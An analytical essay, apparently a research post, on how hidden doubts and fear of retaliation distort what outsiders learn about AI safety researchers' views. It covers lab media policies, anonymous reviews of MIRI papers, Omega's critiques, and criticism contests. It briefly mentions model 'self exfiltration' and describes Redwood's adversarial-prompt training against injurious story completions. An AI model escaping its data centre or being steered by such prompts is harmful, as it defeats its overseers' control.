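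Nate Soares of MIRI replied that earnest attempts to change a company's culture from within were probably even better than public statements, at least for researchers with a low public profile. But several elected officials had told him that people at AI companies talked about the risks without ever asking governments to stop everyone, themselves included. The officials took this as a reason to doubt how serious those people were.

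A few commenters worried that if the appeal succeeded and researchers had to denounce the race to keep their friends' respect, some would make statements more extreme than their real views. That would be preference falsification in the opposite direction, and anyone who counted the statements would overestimate support for a ban.

### Interviews, podcasts and papers

In the same discussion, Nanda explained why company researchers often sound more cheerful in interviews than their views justify. He was describing how he thinks large companies work in general, not Google DeepMind's rules. Employees may talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if the company trusts them not to say anything that could become a damaging headline. Jargon helps because "self exfiltration" sounds less alarming than a model escaping from a data centre. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit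 a podcast before release, and hosts tend to agree because they want to interview other employees later.

Someone who broke these rules would probably just stop getting permission for interviews. Nanda thought a company might dismiss an employee who kept giving inflammatory interviews after being told to stop, though he wasn't sure even of that. He said he tried to say only true things and avoided topics he could say nothing worthwhile about. He admitted that people who watched his recent interview with 80,000 Hours and assumed he was fully speaking his mind might draw some wrong conclusions. He advised against ever assuming this about anyone who represents a large company in public.

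Soares found this much more troubling than Nanda did. He said that if a researcher could lose access to the media for remarking in passing that the race was insane, the company would be using its alignment researchers to make itself look responsible. He suggested that researchers make the remark, wait for the warning and then contest it. Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into a media policy, because the people who enforce it are employed to protect the company's image, and how they do that reveals little about how other parts of the company make safety decisions.

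Staff can also be far more afraid of speaking publicly than the rules warrant. A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about it, which was worse at OpenAI. Looking back, they often couldn't find anything concrete worth fearing. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them.

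Companies also review research papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work. The employee said this affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

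If that is accurate, the published research of AI companies is a biased sample of what their staff have found and think. Google DeepMind did let Nanda's team publish its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. But those results were about the weaknesses of a research tool, and a paper that undermined the company's case for releasing a product might have been harder to publish.

### What silence can tell an outsider

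Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom doubt its main alignment agenda, and only four of the doubters say so publicly. Of the 96 who say nothing, 37.5% are doubters, so an outsider who already knew that 40% of all the researchers had doubts would learn almost nothing from one researcher's silence. If 32 of the 40 doubters had spoken instead, only eight of the remaining 68 researchers, about 12%, would be doubters, and silence would be good evidence of agreement. An outsider therefore has to know how freely doubters speak to interpret silence, and the company's rules make that hard to find out.

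In the first case, an outsider who assumed that all 96 silent researchers were supporters would estimate support at 96% when it was 60%, a perception gap of 36 points. A critic who assumed that all 96 secretly shared the critic's doubts would be even further off.

Colleagues can avoid some of these mistakes. The Anthropic employee said that dissent was easy to express at work, Nanda recommended chat channels that the whole company could read, and Gao had told his colleagues at OpenAI what he thought of their case for WebGPT. Staff at one company may therefore know each other's doubts quite well while researchers elsewhere know little about them. A survey would be more useful if it compared how accurately employees and outsiders predict the views of a company's safety staff, since pooling everyone's predictions would hide this difference.

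### A letter that more than a thousand employees signed

Nanda wrote in 2025 that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 company employees publicly asked governments to shut everyone down, themselves included. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nanda signed it too, but this request is much milder than the one he had in mind in 2025, so the number of signatures does not prove him wrong.

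Mowshowitz nevertheless took the letter as strong evidence that support for restraint was greater than he had thought, and Kokotajlo also became more optimistic, largely because of it. Both outsiders had followed the companies closely for years, yet they had apparently underestimated how many employees would sign such a letter. This weakly suggests a perception gap, though about the pace of AI and not about a research agenda.

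Signing carried little risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. By one rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nobody can tell how many of the others disagreed, didn't want to be seen to sign, or never got round to signing. Some signatories also went further than the letter. Gao compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He was still at OpenAI ten months after his reply on LessWrong, so his bluntness had evidently not lost him his job.

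### Staff who criticised their employers

Some employees speak publicly only after they leave. In January 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025) and added that no AI company had a solution to alignment. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly".

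*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic then backed part of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Sam Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

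The person in charge of a company's alignment science said publicly that the company had no plan for the hardest part of the problem, while it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. This is hard to square with the idea that safety staff must pretend their research is going well. But Hubinger and Marks doubted that existing work was enough, and neither named a project at Anthropic that should stop.

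Staff who object inside a company are not necessarily safe either. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Most of her former colleagues can't check either account, so the dismissal may discourage them from objecting whether or not it was retaliation.

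## Anonymous criticism: the reviews of MIRI's papers and the Omega posts

Researchers who fear a funder or an employer can criticise anonymously. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked a group of experts to judge papers from MIRI's agent foundations agenda and published many of their reviews without names. Open Philanthropy knew who the reviewers were and could vouch for them. In 2023 a group calling itself Omega posted long critiques of two alignment organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. Nobody vouched for Omega, and much of the argument that followed was about anonymity itself.

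### Who reviewed MIRI's papers

MIRI had made technical research its main focus only in 2013 and worked mostly outside academia, so few people were clearly qualified to judge the results. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work, preferably by newer staff, and received four papers and one unpublished result. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the work as outsiders. Four Open Philanthropy technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) also read the papers, two to each paper. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

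Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The advisers' names were already public, so anonymity hid only which adviser had written which review.

Two of the three papers dealt with uncertainty about mathematical facts. The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is unknown but fixed, so ordinary probability theory gives the statement "it is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. A reasoner who can't compute the digit should instead say about 1/10, and should make the probabilities for all ten digits add up to 1. One of MIRI's papers gave a method for producing such estimates and improving them over time. An outside reviewer pointed out that the method's running time grew double-exponentially. A method that needs 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, needs about four billion for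 n = 5 and four billion times as many for n = 6. The reviewer also suspected that no general procedure could tell how close an early estimate was to the final one, which would make the early estimates hard to use.

The second paper on this subject was about learning from answers that arrive after ever longer delays. If the answer to question n takes eⁿ steps, a learner who gets one question per step has only 13 answers after a million steps. No method can reliably keep up with the best available predictor with so few answers, so MIRI proved a weaker result under strong assumptions. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the proofs, which MIRI tried to close by publishing a clarification.

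The remaining paper got much better reviews. It described a working program that lets a formal logical system reason about its own proofs, up to a chosen depth. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and recommended supporting more work like it. Both advisers who reviewed it doubted that it would matter for safety, because they expected advanced AI to rely on trained judgement and rules of thumb instead of proofs. One still rated it about as promising as other proposed safety research, and the other rated it lower.

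Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the paper on self-reference as the main exception. It compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

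### What MIRI expected them to say

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to forecast them. He had the most reason to overestimate the agenda's support. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) contains his forecasts and his reply to the reviewers. The table shows the probabilities he gave for the outside reviewers' opinions.

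| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about one's own proofs | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, clearly favourable |
| Probabilities for mathematical claims | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, neither impressed |
| Learning with long delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both largely negative |
| An unfinished draft on approximation | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, not published |

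The reviewers didn't use these grades, so the last column depends on how one reads their wording. But Soares plainly didn't expect much praise. He gave one paper a 20% chance and another a 15% chance of a good verdict from the advisers on whether such work was important for reducing AI risk. His clearest mistake about the reviewers' enthusiasm was underestimating it for the paper about self-reference. He was also too confident that nobody would question the correctness of the paper on delays.

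Pluralistic ignorance would require Soares to underestimate the professors' doubts, and on the whole he did not, though he is only one person and they were not alignment researchers. The scepticism wasn't secret either. One adviser's review referred readers to an article in which Christiano had already argued that the problem of self-reference was less important than MIRI thought.

Soares accepted much of the criticism in his reply. He agreed that neither paper on mathematical uncertainty was compelling by itself, and said they were valuable for showing that two simple methods were hard to combine. Trying to combine them had led MIRI to logical induction, a much more general result. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first.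 Reviews of individual papers could hardly settle either question. MIRI was comfortable enough with the dispute to use it in *MIRI update and fundraising case* to explain to donors how its approach differed from others.

### The grants that followed

After this verdict, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy might have given $1.5 million a year for two years if it had not had reservations about agent foundations. It said it made the grant because it was uncertain of its judgement, and because MIRI brought people into the field and thought differently from everyone else. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the reviews.

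A year later Open Philanthropy raised the grant to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes this largely to one very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher, described as interested in AI safety and widely regarded as outstanding. The other advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it now thought MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had since made several other grants in the field.

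Readers could not check the new reviewer's credentials and had to trust Open Philanthropy's description. That is easier than trusting an unknown critic, because a funder that exaggerated would risk its own reputation. But the funder also chose the reviewers and decided how much weight to give each, and it gave one admirer more weight than several sceptics.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy made MIRI another grant, of about $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). By then MIRI had begun keeping much of its research private. It later said the research directions it had been pursuing had failed, and it now works mainly on policy and public communication. Today's leading AI systems came out of deep learning, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected agent foundations to be least useful in that case. So far the sceptics look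 right about the agenda, though the alternatives they preferred haven't solved alignment either.

### Dewey's signed doubts

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his doubts under his own name. They concerned the core of the agenda, the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He thought such a description had about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. If the theory matured and researchers did little other alignment work, he gave it a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research, because he saw more promise in training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback.

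Dewey still favoured funding some of the work, since few others would, and thought MIRI was about the right size. He also gave weight to the views of thoughtful people at MIRI, who were much more optimistic than he was, and said it would be wrong to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. Outsiders can easily mistake this kind of honest deference for insincere support, but Dewey explained his, so readers could see both his own doubts and how far he had adjusted them.

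One of Dewey's arguments shows why hidden opinions matter even to someone who speaks freely. He counted it against the agenda that so few AI researchers championed it, which is sound only if researchers who admire an idea tend to say so. He saw this problem because he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't think these explained the lack of support for the rest of the agenda, because the 2016 reviewers had summarised the papers accurately and praised one of them. He would have expected people put off by MIRI's style to write cruder and more dismissive reviews.

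In the comments, one reader objected that Christiano's alternative might look better only because fewer people had criticised it in public. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their objections. The reader worried that each had thought of a different problem and decided it wasn't too serious, without knowing how many problems the others had found. If ten people each know of a different flaw and say nothing, each will think the proposal has one flaw when it has ten. They would underestimate the case against it even if they knew how many colleagues had doubts. Christiano replied that his proposal was easier to criticise because it was more concrete than MIRI's, and that many of its difficulties would eventually affect MIRI's approach too.

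The same reader pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment methods based on it. Two of them also worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had funded without seeking out similarly sceptical advisers. Someone else replied that Christiano had started out working on MIRI's approach and knew it as well as almost anyone outside the institute. They could have this argument only because Open Philanthropy had published the advisers' names.

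Soares thanked Dewey for a "solid summary" and corrected some details. But Dewey took little risk by signing his criticism, since he worked for the funder and was criticising a grantee. A grantee who criticised Open Philanthropy, or an organisation close to it, would have risked more.

### Omega's critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

Omega's two main authors were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They set out to examine alignment organisations that received more than $10 million a year. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, they said they were leaving out MIRI and OpenAI because others had already criticised both. They would have liked to sign their work but believed this would "not be a wise move professionally speaking".

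Omega later gave its reasons more fully. It said that newcomers tended to choose organisations by their prominence, while most of the criticism it had heard came up in private conversations that junior people rarely joined. Organisations were already making the positive case for themselves to recruits and funders, and critics got little reward. The authors said they were giving up credit for the work to protect themselves from retaliation. They named no one who had threatened them, so this is evidence that they feared retaliation but not that their fear was justified.

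Redwood, a non-profit founded in 2021, had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third paid for Constellation, the Berkeley office where several alignment groups and some of Open Philanthropy's own staff worked. Omega sent Redwood a draft of its post and made corrections before publishing it in March 2023. Omega argued that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers, published too little, and had achieved too little for the money. It also criticised the work culture and Redwood's personal ties to Open Philanthropy, one of whose two chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

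Omega's main example of poor research judgement was Redwood's project to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt. Researchers searched for prompts that made the model fail, then trained it on those failures. Redwood had admitted that the result fell well short of the project's aim. Omega called the failure "wholly unsurprising", because machine-learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models robust against such attacks, with little success.

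Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood on some of its work, replied under his own name that one could say this about any ambitious project that fails. He said people had advised him against many of his most successful projects, and would have felt vindicated if those had failed. Omega answered that it had meant to criticise how Redwood carried out the project, not the choice of problem, and changed the post. Some of Omega's contributors came to think more highly of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, after Steinhardt compared him favourably with researchers at top universities.

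Omega's argument about money also needed correcting. Omega wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year, but did not produce 3.5 times as much. Redwood's $21 million over two years gives that ratio, but it includes Constellation's share. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, objected to using that total, and Omega agreed that $14 million was the better figure for Redwood's own work. That is about $7 million a year, or 2.3 times the Center's funding.

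Thomas said that he shared many of Omega's concerns and that Redwood's research output was too low, partly because of how he and his colleagues had organised and managed it. He disagreed with other parts of the post. One commenter was surprised that he hadn't addressed the shortage of senior researchers or the conflicts of interest.

The post also discussed Redwood, which had brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on mechanistic interpretability, a popular agenda. Omega understood that Redwood was now moving away from the subject and did not plan to continue with it for more than another six months. This was before the boom in sparse autoencoders. An organisation can drop an agenda without thinking it worthless, but newcomers choosing a subject would have wanted to know. If Omega was right, the anonymous post made public an early case of the quiet pivot that Dan Hendrycks described in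 2025.

Omega had also heard that some of Redwood's leaders thought other alignment organisations, such as Anthropic, were making false claims in their papers. If so, these leaders had a serious doubt that they did not publish. But Omega's unnamed authors were repeating unnamed sources, and they did not indicate which papers or claims the leaders had in mind.

Omega's second post, in June 2023, was about Conjecture, a London start-up that had raised about $10 million from venture capitalists since late 2021. Because that total covered more than a year, it isn't clear that Conjecture met Omega's own threshold of $10 million a year. Omega considered most of Conjecture's published research low-quality, thought the company had grown too fast, questioned the character and trustworthiness of its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and advised people against working there. Omega again shared a draft,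 and published the company's response with the post.

Readers were more critical this time. One argued that it was unfair to judge a company by its early output when the company was deliberately taking long shots, since such research produces little until something works. The same reader warned that if critics punished every early failure, alignment researchers would retreat to small, safe projects. Omega later softened its advice. It still wouldn't generally recommend working at Conjecture until the company dealt with the main concerns, but it said Conjecture could be the best choice for a few people who liked its current approach and could work without much guidance.

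### The argument over anonymity

One reader who had liked the first post thought that the second relied too much on confidential sources, which turned parts of it into "he said / she said" between Omega and Conjecture. Omega had claimed, for instance, that the company had damaged the cause of AI safety among British policymakers. The authors, their sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, so the reader could do nothing with the claim. The reader also noted that the authors could not draw on any trust they had earned under their real names. Omega said it was frustrated too, but that it trusted its sources and did not always control what it could reveal. It advised people considering a job at Conjecture to ask others they trusted.

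*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* went further, asking Omega to disclose immediately who funded and employed its members and what conflicts of interest they had, and calling for the community to agree on principles for anonymous criticism. Omega had warned readers not to assume it was unbiased or had nothing to gain, which the author thought made disclosure more urgent. The author also argued that a dishonest critic trying to avoid blame would behave much as Omega had. One possible compromise was for a small panel of trusted people from different organisations to check an anonymous critic's credentials and interests without revealing their name.

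The critic had created a throwaway account to write this. Another reader said that if people felt they needed one even to criticise a pseudonymous account, they were more afraid to speak than the reader had expected, which seemed to justify Omega's caution. The critic saw no inconsistency and offered to go through verification if the community set up a procedure.

The demand for disclosure was reasonable, but in such a small field the details that would have made the authors more credible could also have identified them. Suppose 400 people work in the field and 80 have more than four years' technical experience. Omega's description of its technical author then leaves 80 candidates. If the author also names a funder, a former employer and a city, perhaps five remain, and colleagues may recognise the prose. A trusted panel would avoid this by confirming, without publishing the details, that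 the author was experienced and had no stake in a rival. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it described the admirer of logical induction.

Anonymity also removes only some of the drawbacks of criticism. If a funder has only a one in ten chance of finding out who wrote a criticism, the expected loss in the earlier example based on Ozzie Gooen's essay falls from about three weeks of work to about two days. But Omega said the Conjecture post had taken many weekends, and its authors got no professional credit for it, which is one problem that prizes for criticism are meant to solve. Omega's non-technical author was upset by the hostile comments, and thought people might have phrased them differently if they had known who they were addressing.

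Some people in the same discussions criticised powerful organisations under their own names. Steinhardt, whose research group had received $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy, wrote that he was disappointed that it had not funded several excellent academics and that he suspected a bias against academia. He added that Open Philanthropy knew his opinion and disagreed. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that they should have contacted some of those academics sooner. However, Steinhardt was an established professor, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior researcher who wrote the same thing.

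### How many people are behind an anonymous doubt

After the Conjecture post, a commenter whom Omega addressed as Oli, apparently Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, wrote that he had been considering a post about his own "substantial concerns about Conjecture". This is direct evidence that a prominent member of the community had unpublished doubts about an alignment organisation. He strongly disagreed with Omega's critiques of both organisations, so his concerns probably differed from Omega's. He didn't say that fear had held him back, and Habryka had criticised more powerful organisations by name, so he may just not have found the time. Much as in the threshold example, Omega's post led him to reveal that he had concerns, though not what they were. He also offered to help with future posts.

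He was still only one person, and although anonymity makes people more willing to voice doubts, anonymous criticism is poor evidence of how common those doubts are. Omega wrote that more than ten people, five of them members of Constellation, had described a pressure to conform or defer there, for example in conversations over lunch. Omega said people felt they had to fit in with what they thought funders and senior figures wanted. If so, some may have been hiding doubts about research, but Omega didn't say which opinions they kept to themselves.

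Readers also couldn't tell whether the ten were independent of one another, or how many other people Omega had asked. One commenter thought the complaint too vague to mean much, since every workplace puts some pressure on people to behave in certain ways. A woman who worked at Constellation had never felt she had to defer to anyone, though she admitted she was happy to stand her ground and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered others.

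The commissioned reviews are better evidence than the Omega posts of how common the criticism was. MIRI put forward the papers and Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers before anyone knew the verdicts, so admirers had as much chance to respond as critics. When people write anonymous posts on their own initiative, satisfied colleagues have no reason to join in. But the 2016 reviews came from a dozen selected experts, most of whom worked outside the alignment field. To find out how many alignment researchers shared the reviewers' doubts, Open Philanthropy would have had to survey a representative sample.

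Without such a count, an anonymous post can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how many people agree with it. Someone who dislikes the organisation being criticised may imagine that Omega speaks for a silent majority, while an admirer may dismiss Omega as two people with a grudge. Neither learns much from the upvotes, because readers also upvote posts they disagree with but are glad someone wrote.

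### Feedback forms and throwaway accounts

Researchers can give anonymous feedback without writing a long critique. Redwood had an anonymous feedback form when Omega published its post about the organisation. Omega offered a form too, and promised to copy submissions into the comments. When a form is private, only its owner sees the doubts people submit. If 30 people write to an organisation to say that its main project is hopeless, its managers will know that the doubt is common, but each of the 30 may still feel alone. The anonymous reporting channels that California now requires of large AI companies have the same limitation.

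Neither Redwood nor Omega seems to have published the number of submissions it received. A count of zero would be hard to interpret anyway, since people may have no complaints, may not know about the form, or may doubt that it is anonymous.

Throwaway and pseudonymous accounts leave only a thin public record. In 2023 Omega planned to continue its criticism with other large organisations, but a copy of its LessWrong profile saved in May 2026 shows just a handful of posts. Its authors may have run out of time or patience, or taken jobs that made the work awkward, and because they are anonymous, hardly anyone can ask them.

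## Prizes for criticism: the contests of 2022 and 2023

The Omega critiques took many weekends to write and earned their writers no professional credit. In 2022 and 2023, sponsors in and around effective altruism tried paying critics instead. One contest's organisers awarded $120,000 for criticism of effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 for essays that challenged its beliefs about AI. The FTX Future Fund offered larger prizes but collapsed before it could award them. No sponsor asked for criticism of alignment research agendas in particular, and most winners wrote about something else.

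### The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest

Lizka Vaintrob of the Centre for Effective Altruism and two co-organisers opened the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest in June 2022. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) wrote that they wanted to "break patterns of pluralistic ignorance", including about how sceptical experts are. They also worried that a growing movement would become too deferential, and that careful work such as fact-checking earns little recognition.

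Entrants could criticise ideas, projects or organisations, anonymously or in private if they wished. The prizes were $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, with a possible $100,000 for work likely to cause a major change of course. Judges were to consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important, and to look for seven qualities, such as being novel, constructive and easy to check. Several of the ten judges worked for organisations that entrants might want to criticise, including Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism. No judge had a veto, and judges with a conflict of interest were supposed to step aside.

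The organisers received 341 entries and disqualified about 45, mostly because the authors had written them too early. They gave prizes to 31 posts, but nobody won the $100,000 prize. The table groups the winning posts by subject.

| Subject | Winning posts | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Specific organisations, such as GiveWell and Open Philanthropy | 9 | $44,000 |
| Philosophy and ethics | 9 | $32,000 |
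| AI timelines and arms races | 2 | $25,000 |
| Effective altruism as a community or way of life | 9 | $17,000 |
| Climate and energy | 2 | $2,000 |

Judging by the organisers' summaries, none of the public winners evaluated an alignment research agenda. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing an influential report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would scale to AGI, and whether anyone could specify a searchable set of alternatives certain to include one that would. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for a history of how well-meaning people talked themselves into a nuclear arms race. He warned that AI researchers might do the same.

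The organisers did not publish a breakdown of the 310 losing entries, so it is unclear whether people avoided criticising alignment agendas or the judges passed over those who did. Any shortage of such entries could also have an innocent explanation, since someone with doubts about sparse autoencoders would more naturally post them on the Alignment Forum than enter them in a contest about effective altruism.

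### What a prize can buy

In the earlier example based on Ozzie Gooen's essay, the expected cost of criticising a funder was about three weeks' work, or about $6,000 for a researcher who earns $100,000 a year. The Red Teaming Contest paid an average of $350 per entry, and Open Philanthropy's contest paid about $1,700. A talented critic could expect more, but even a one in four chance of winning $20,000 is worth only $5,000, before counting the time spent writing the essay.

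Prizes of this size are therefore most likely to attract people who have little to fear and only lacked an incentive. Alex Bates, who won the most money, described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism. He had rebuilt GiveWell's model for comparing charities and found that it did not account for uncertainty.

One commenter asked what the organisers would do to prevent a backlash against entrants, given how much in effective altruism depends on personal networks. Fin Moorhouse, one of the organisers, replied that the best plan would depend on the case. He invited worried entrants to get in touch and suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team could help. The offer was sensible, but it could not protect entrants from a grantmaker who still held an essay against them two years later.

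The winners seem to have known the risk. Of the nine winning posts about specific organisations, two came from anonymous accounts, and the judges agreed to keep a third private. All nine winning posts on philosophy had named authors. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people find it safer to dispute an organisation's moral theory than its performance.

### Sweeping and specific criticism

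Zvi Mowshowitz entered a critique of the contest itself, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022). He argued that effective altruists welcomed criticism of their tactics and, for the most part, their strategy, but not of their basic framework. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the organisers took for granted, starting with utilitarianism.

He objected most strongly to the request for "constructive" criticism. He pointed out that managers often silence people by telling them not to report a problem unless they have a solution, and that a red team's job is to find weaknesses, not repair them. He also thought that the formats the organisers suggested, such as fact-checking and evaluating organisations, would mostly produce narrow criticism, and that an all-insider panel would put off anyone with something unwelcome to say. He wanted the judges to drop the list of qualities and ask only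 whether an entry had changed their minds.

The organisers had answered some of this in advance. They wrote in their announcement that entries didn't have to meet every criterion and could just point out where something was going wrong. In the comments, Moorhouse defended the choice of insiders as judges. He said that their involvement showed that important organisations took the contest seriously, and that people who knew the field were best placed to spot underrated criticism.

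Scott Alexander thought Mowshowitz had the problem backwards. *Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (Alexander, 2022) uses his own profession, psychiatry, as an example. At a big conference, psychiatrists will cheerfully agree that their field is systemically racist, since none of them is being accused of anything in particular. If you ask why they prescribe one form of ketamine for depression when another might do as well, they get offended, because the question implies that they are failing their patients and that other doctors are doing better.

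Alexander saw the same pattern among effective altruists. They readily agreed with an essay that called them too individualistic, but argued hard over Nuño Sempere's claim that Open Philanthropy had spent $200 million on criminal justice reform to less effect than its global health grants. Alexander could name people who would lose status if Sempere was right, but no one who would lose status because of the essay on individualism.

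In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, he added that he did not think the movement's openness was fake. He also thought it fair to ask for some kinds of criticism and not others, just as a pastor can ask whether the congregation can hear the sermons without having to welcome arguments that God doesn't exist.

The list of winners gives each of them some support. In about half of their comments on the ten largest prizes, the judges complained about vague or missing recommendations, as Mowshowitz would have predicted. They also faulted his entry for offering few recommendations that effective altruists could act on, and gave it $1,000. But they gave $20,000 to Lukas Gloor for rebuilding population ethics on a new foundation, and only $5,000 to Sempere. At least one judge felt that Sempere had insinuated more than the evidence justified.

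Bates's winning critique was extremely specific, which seems to count against Alexander's argument. But GiveWell publishes its models and wanted people to check them, the judges weren't sure that its recommendations should change as a result, and nobody lost a grant or a reputation. Whether a criticism is broad or narrow may matter less than whether an identifiable person would suffer if it were accepted.

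This fits Gooen's impression that people in AI safety discuss research directions candidly but rarely evaluate organisations in public. People in a field could therefore express a lot of pessimism publicly and still not voice their doubts about its main projects. Stephen Casper's grading of Anthropic's paper is one exception.

### The criticism that did not win

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, funded the Red Teaming Contest. One post the judges considered argued that effective altruists' dependence on Bankman-Fried gave them an incentive to adopt views that suited him, and that they had not acknowledged this conflict of interest. It won no prize, though one judge later included it in a list of posts worth reading. When the organisers announced the winners on 1 October 2022, the first commenter asked why nobody was examining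 where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from.

FTX went bankrupt six weeks later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The losing post hadn't predicted this, and the judge who praised it disagreed with some of its claims, so its failure to win doesn't show that the judges were protecting their sponsor. But an entrant who suspected the sponsor of wrongdoing had good reason to doubt that the contest was the right place to say so.

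Mowshowitz later wrote on LessWrong that his entry, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, was "largely a failed experiment" and had probably not changed any minds. One reader disagreed and thought it had aged very well. The reader wrote that the contest had done nothing to avert the approaching disaster and that the top prizes had gone to long, well-formatted essays with incremental suggestions.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

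In September 2022, shortly before it collapsed, the Future Fund also offered prizes to people who could change its views on AI. The table, based on *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), shows those views and how far an entrant had to shift them to win. "Catastrophe" here means that humanity goes extinct, or permanently loses most of its potential, because it has lost control of an AGI.

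| Claim | Fund's probability | Prize if lowered to | Prize if raised to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if there is AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Anyone whose published analysis moved the fund to one of these thresholds would receive $500,000, enough to outweigh most fears of harming one's career. Outsiders could have checked whether a winning essay had changed the fund's beliefs, because the fund had stated those beliefs and the size of the change it would pay for, but the competition ended when FTX collapsed.

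Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller successor. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) described it in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* as a way to find considerations that might change the funder's views. Essays had to address the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, and the funder withheld their names so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to their opinions. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe.

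Open Philanthropy did more to counter pluralistic ignorance by publishing those ranges than an essay could. Researchers who had assumed that the largest funder had one firm view of AI risk could see that its staff's estimates differed by a factor of ten.

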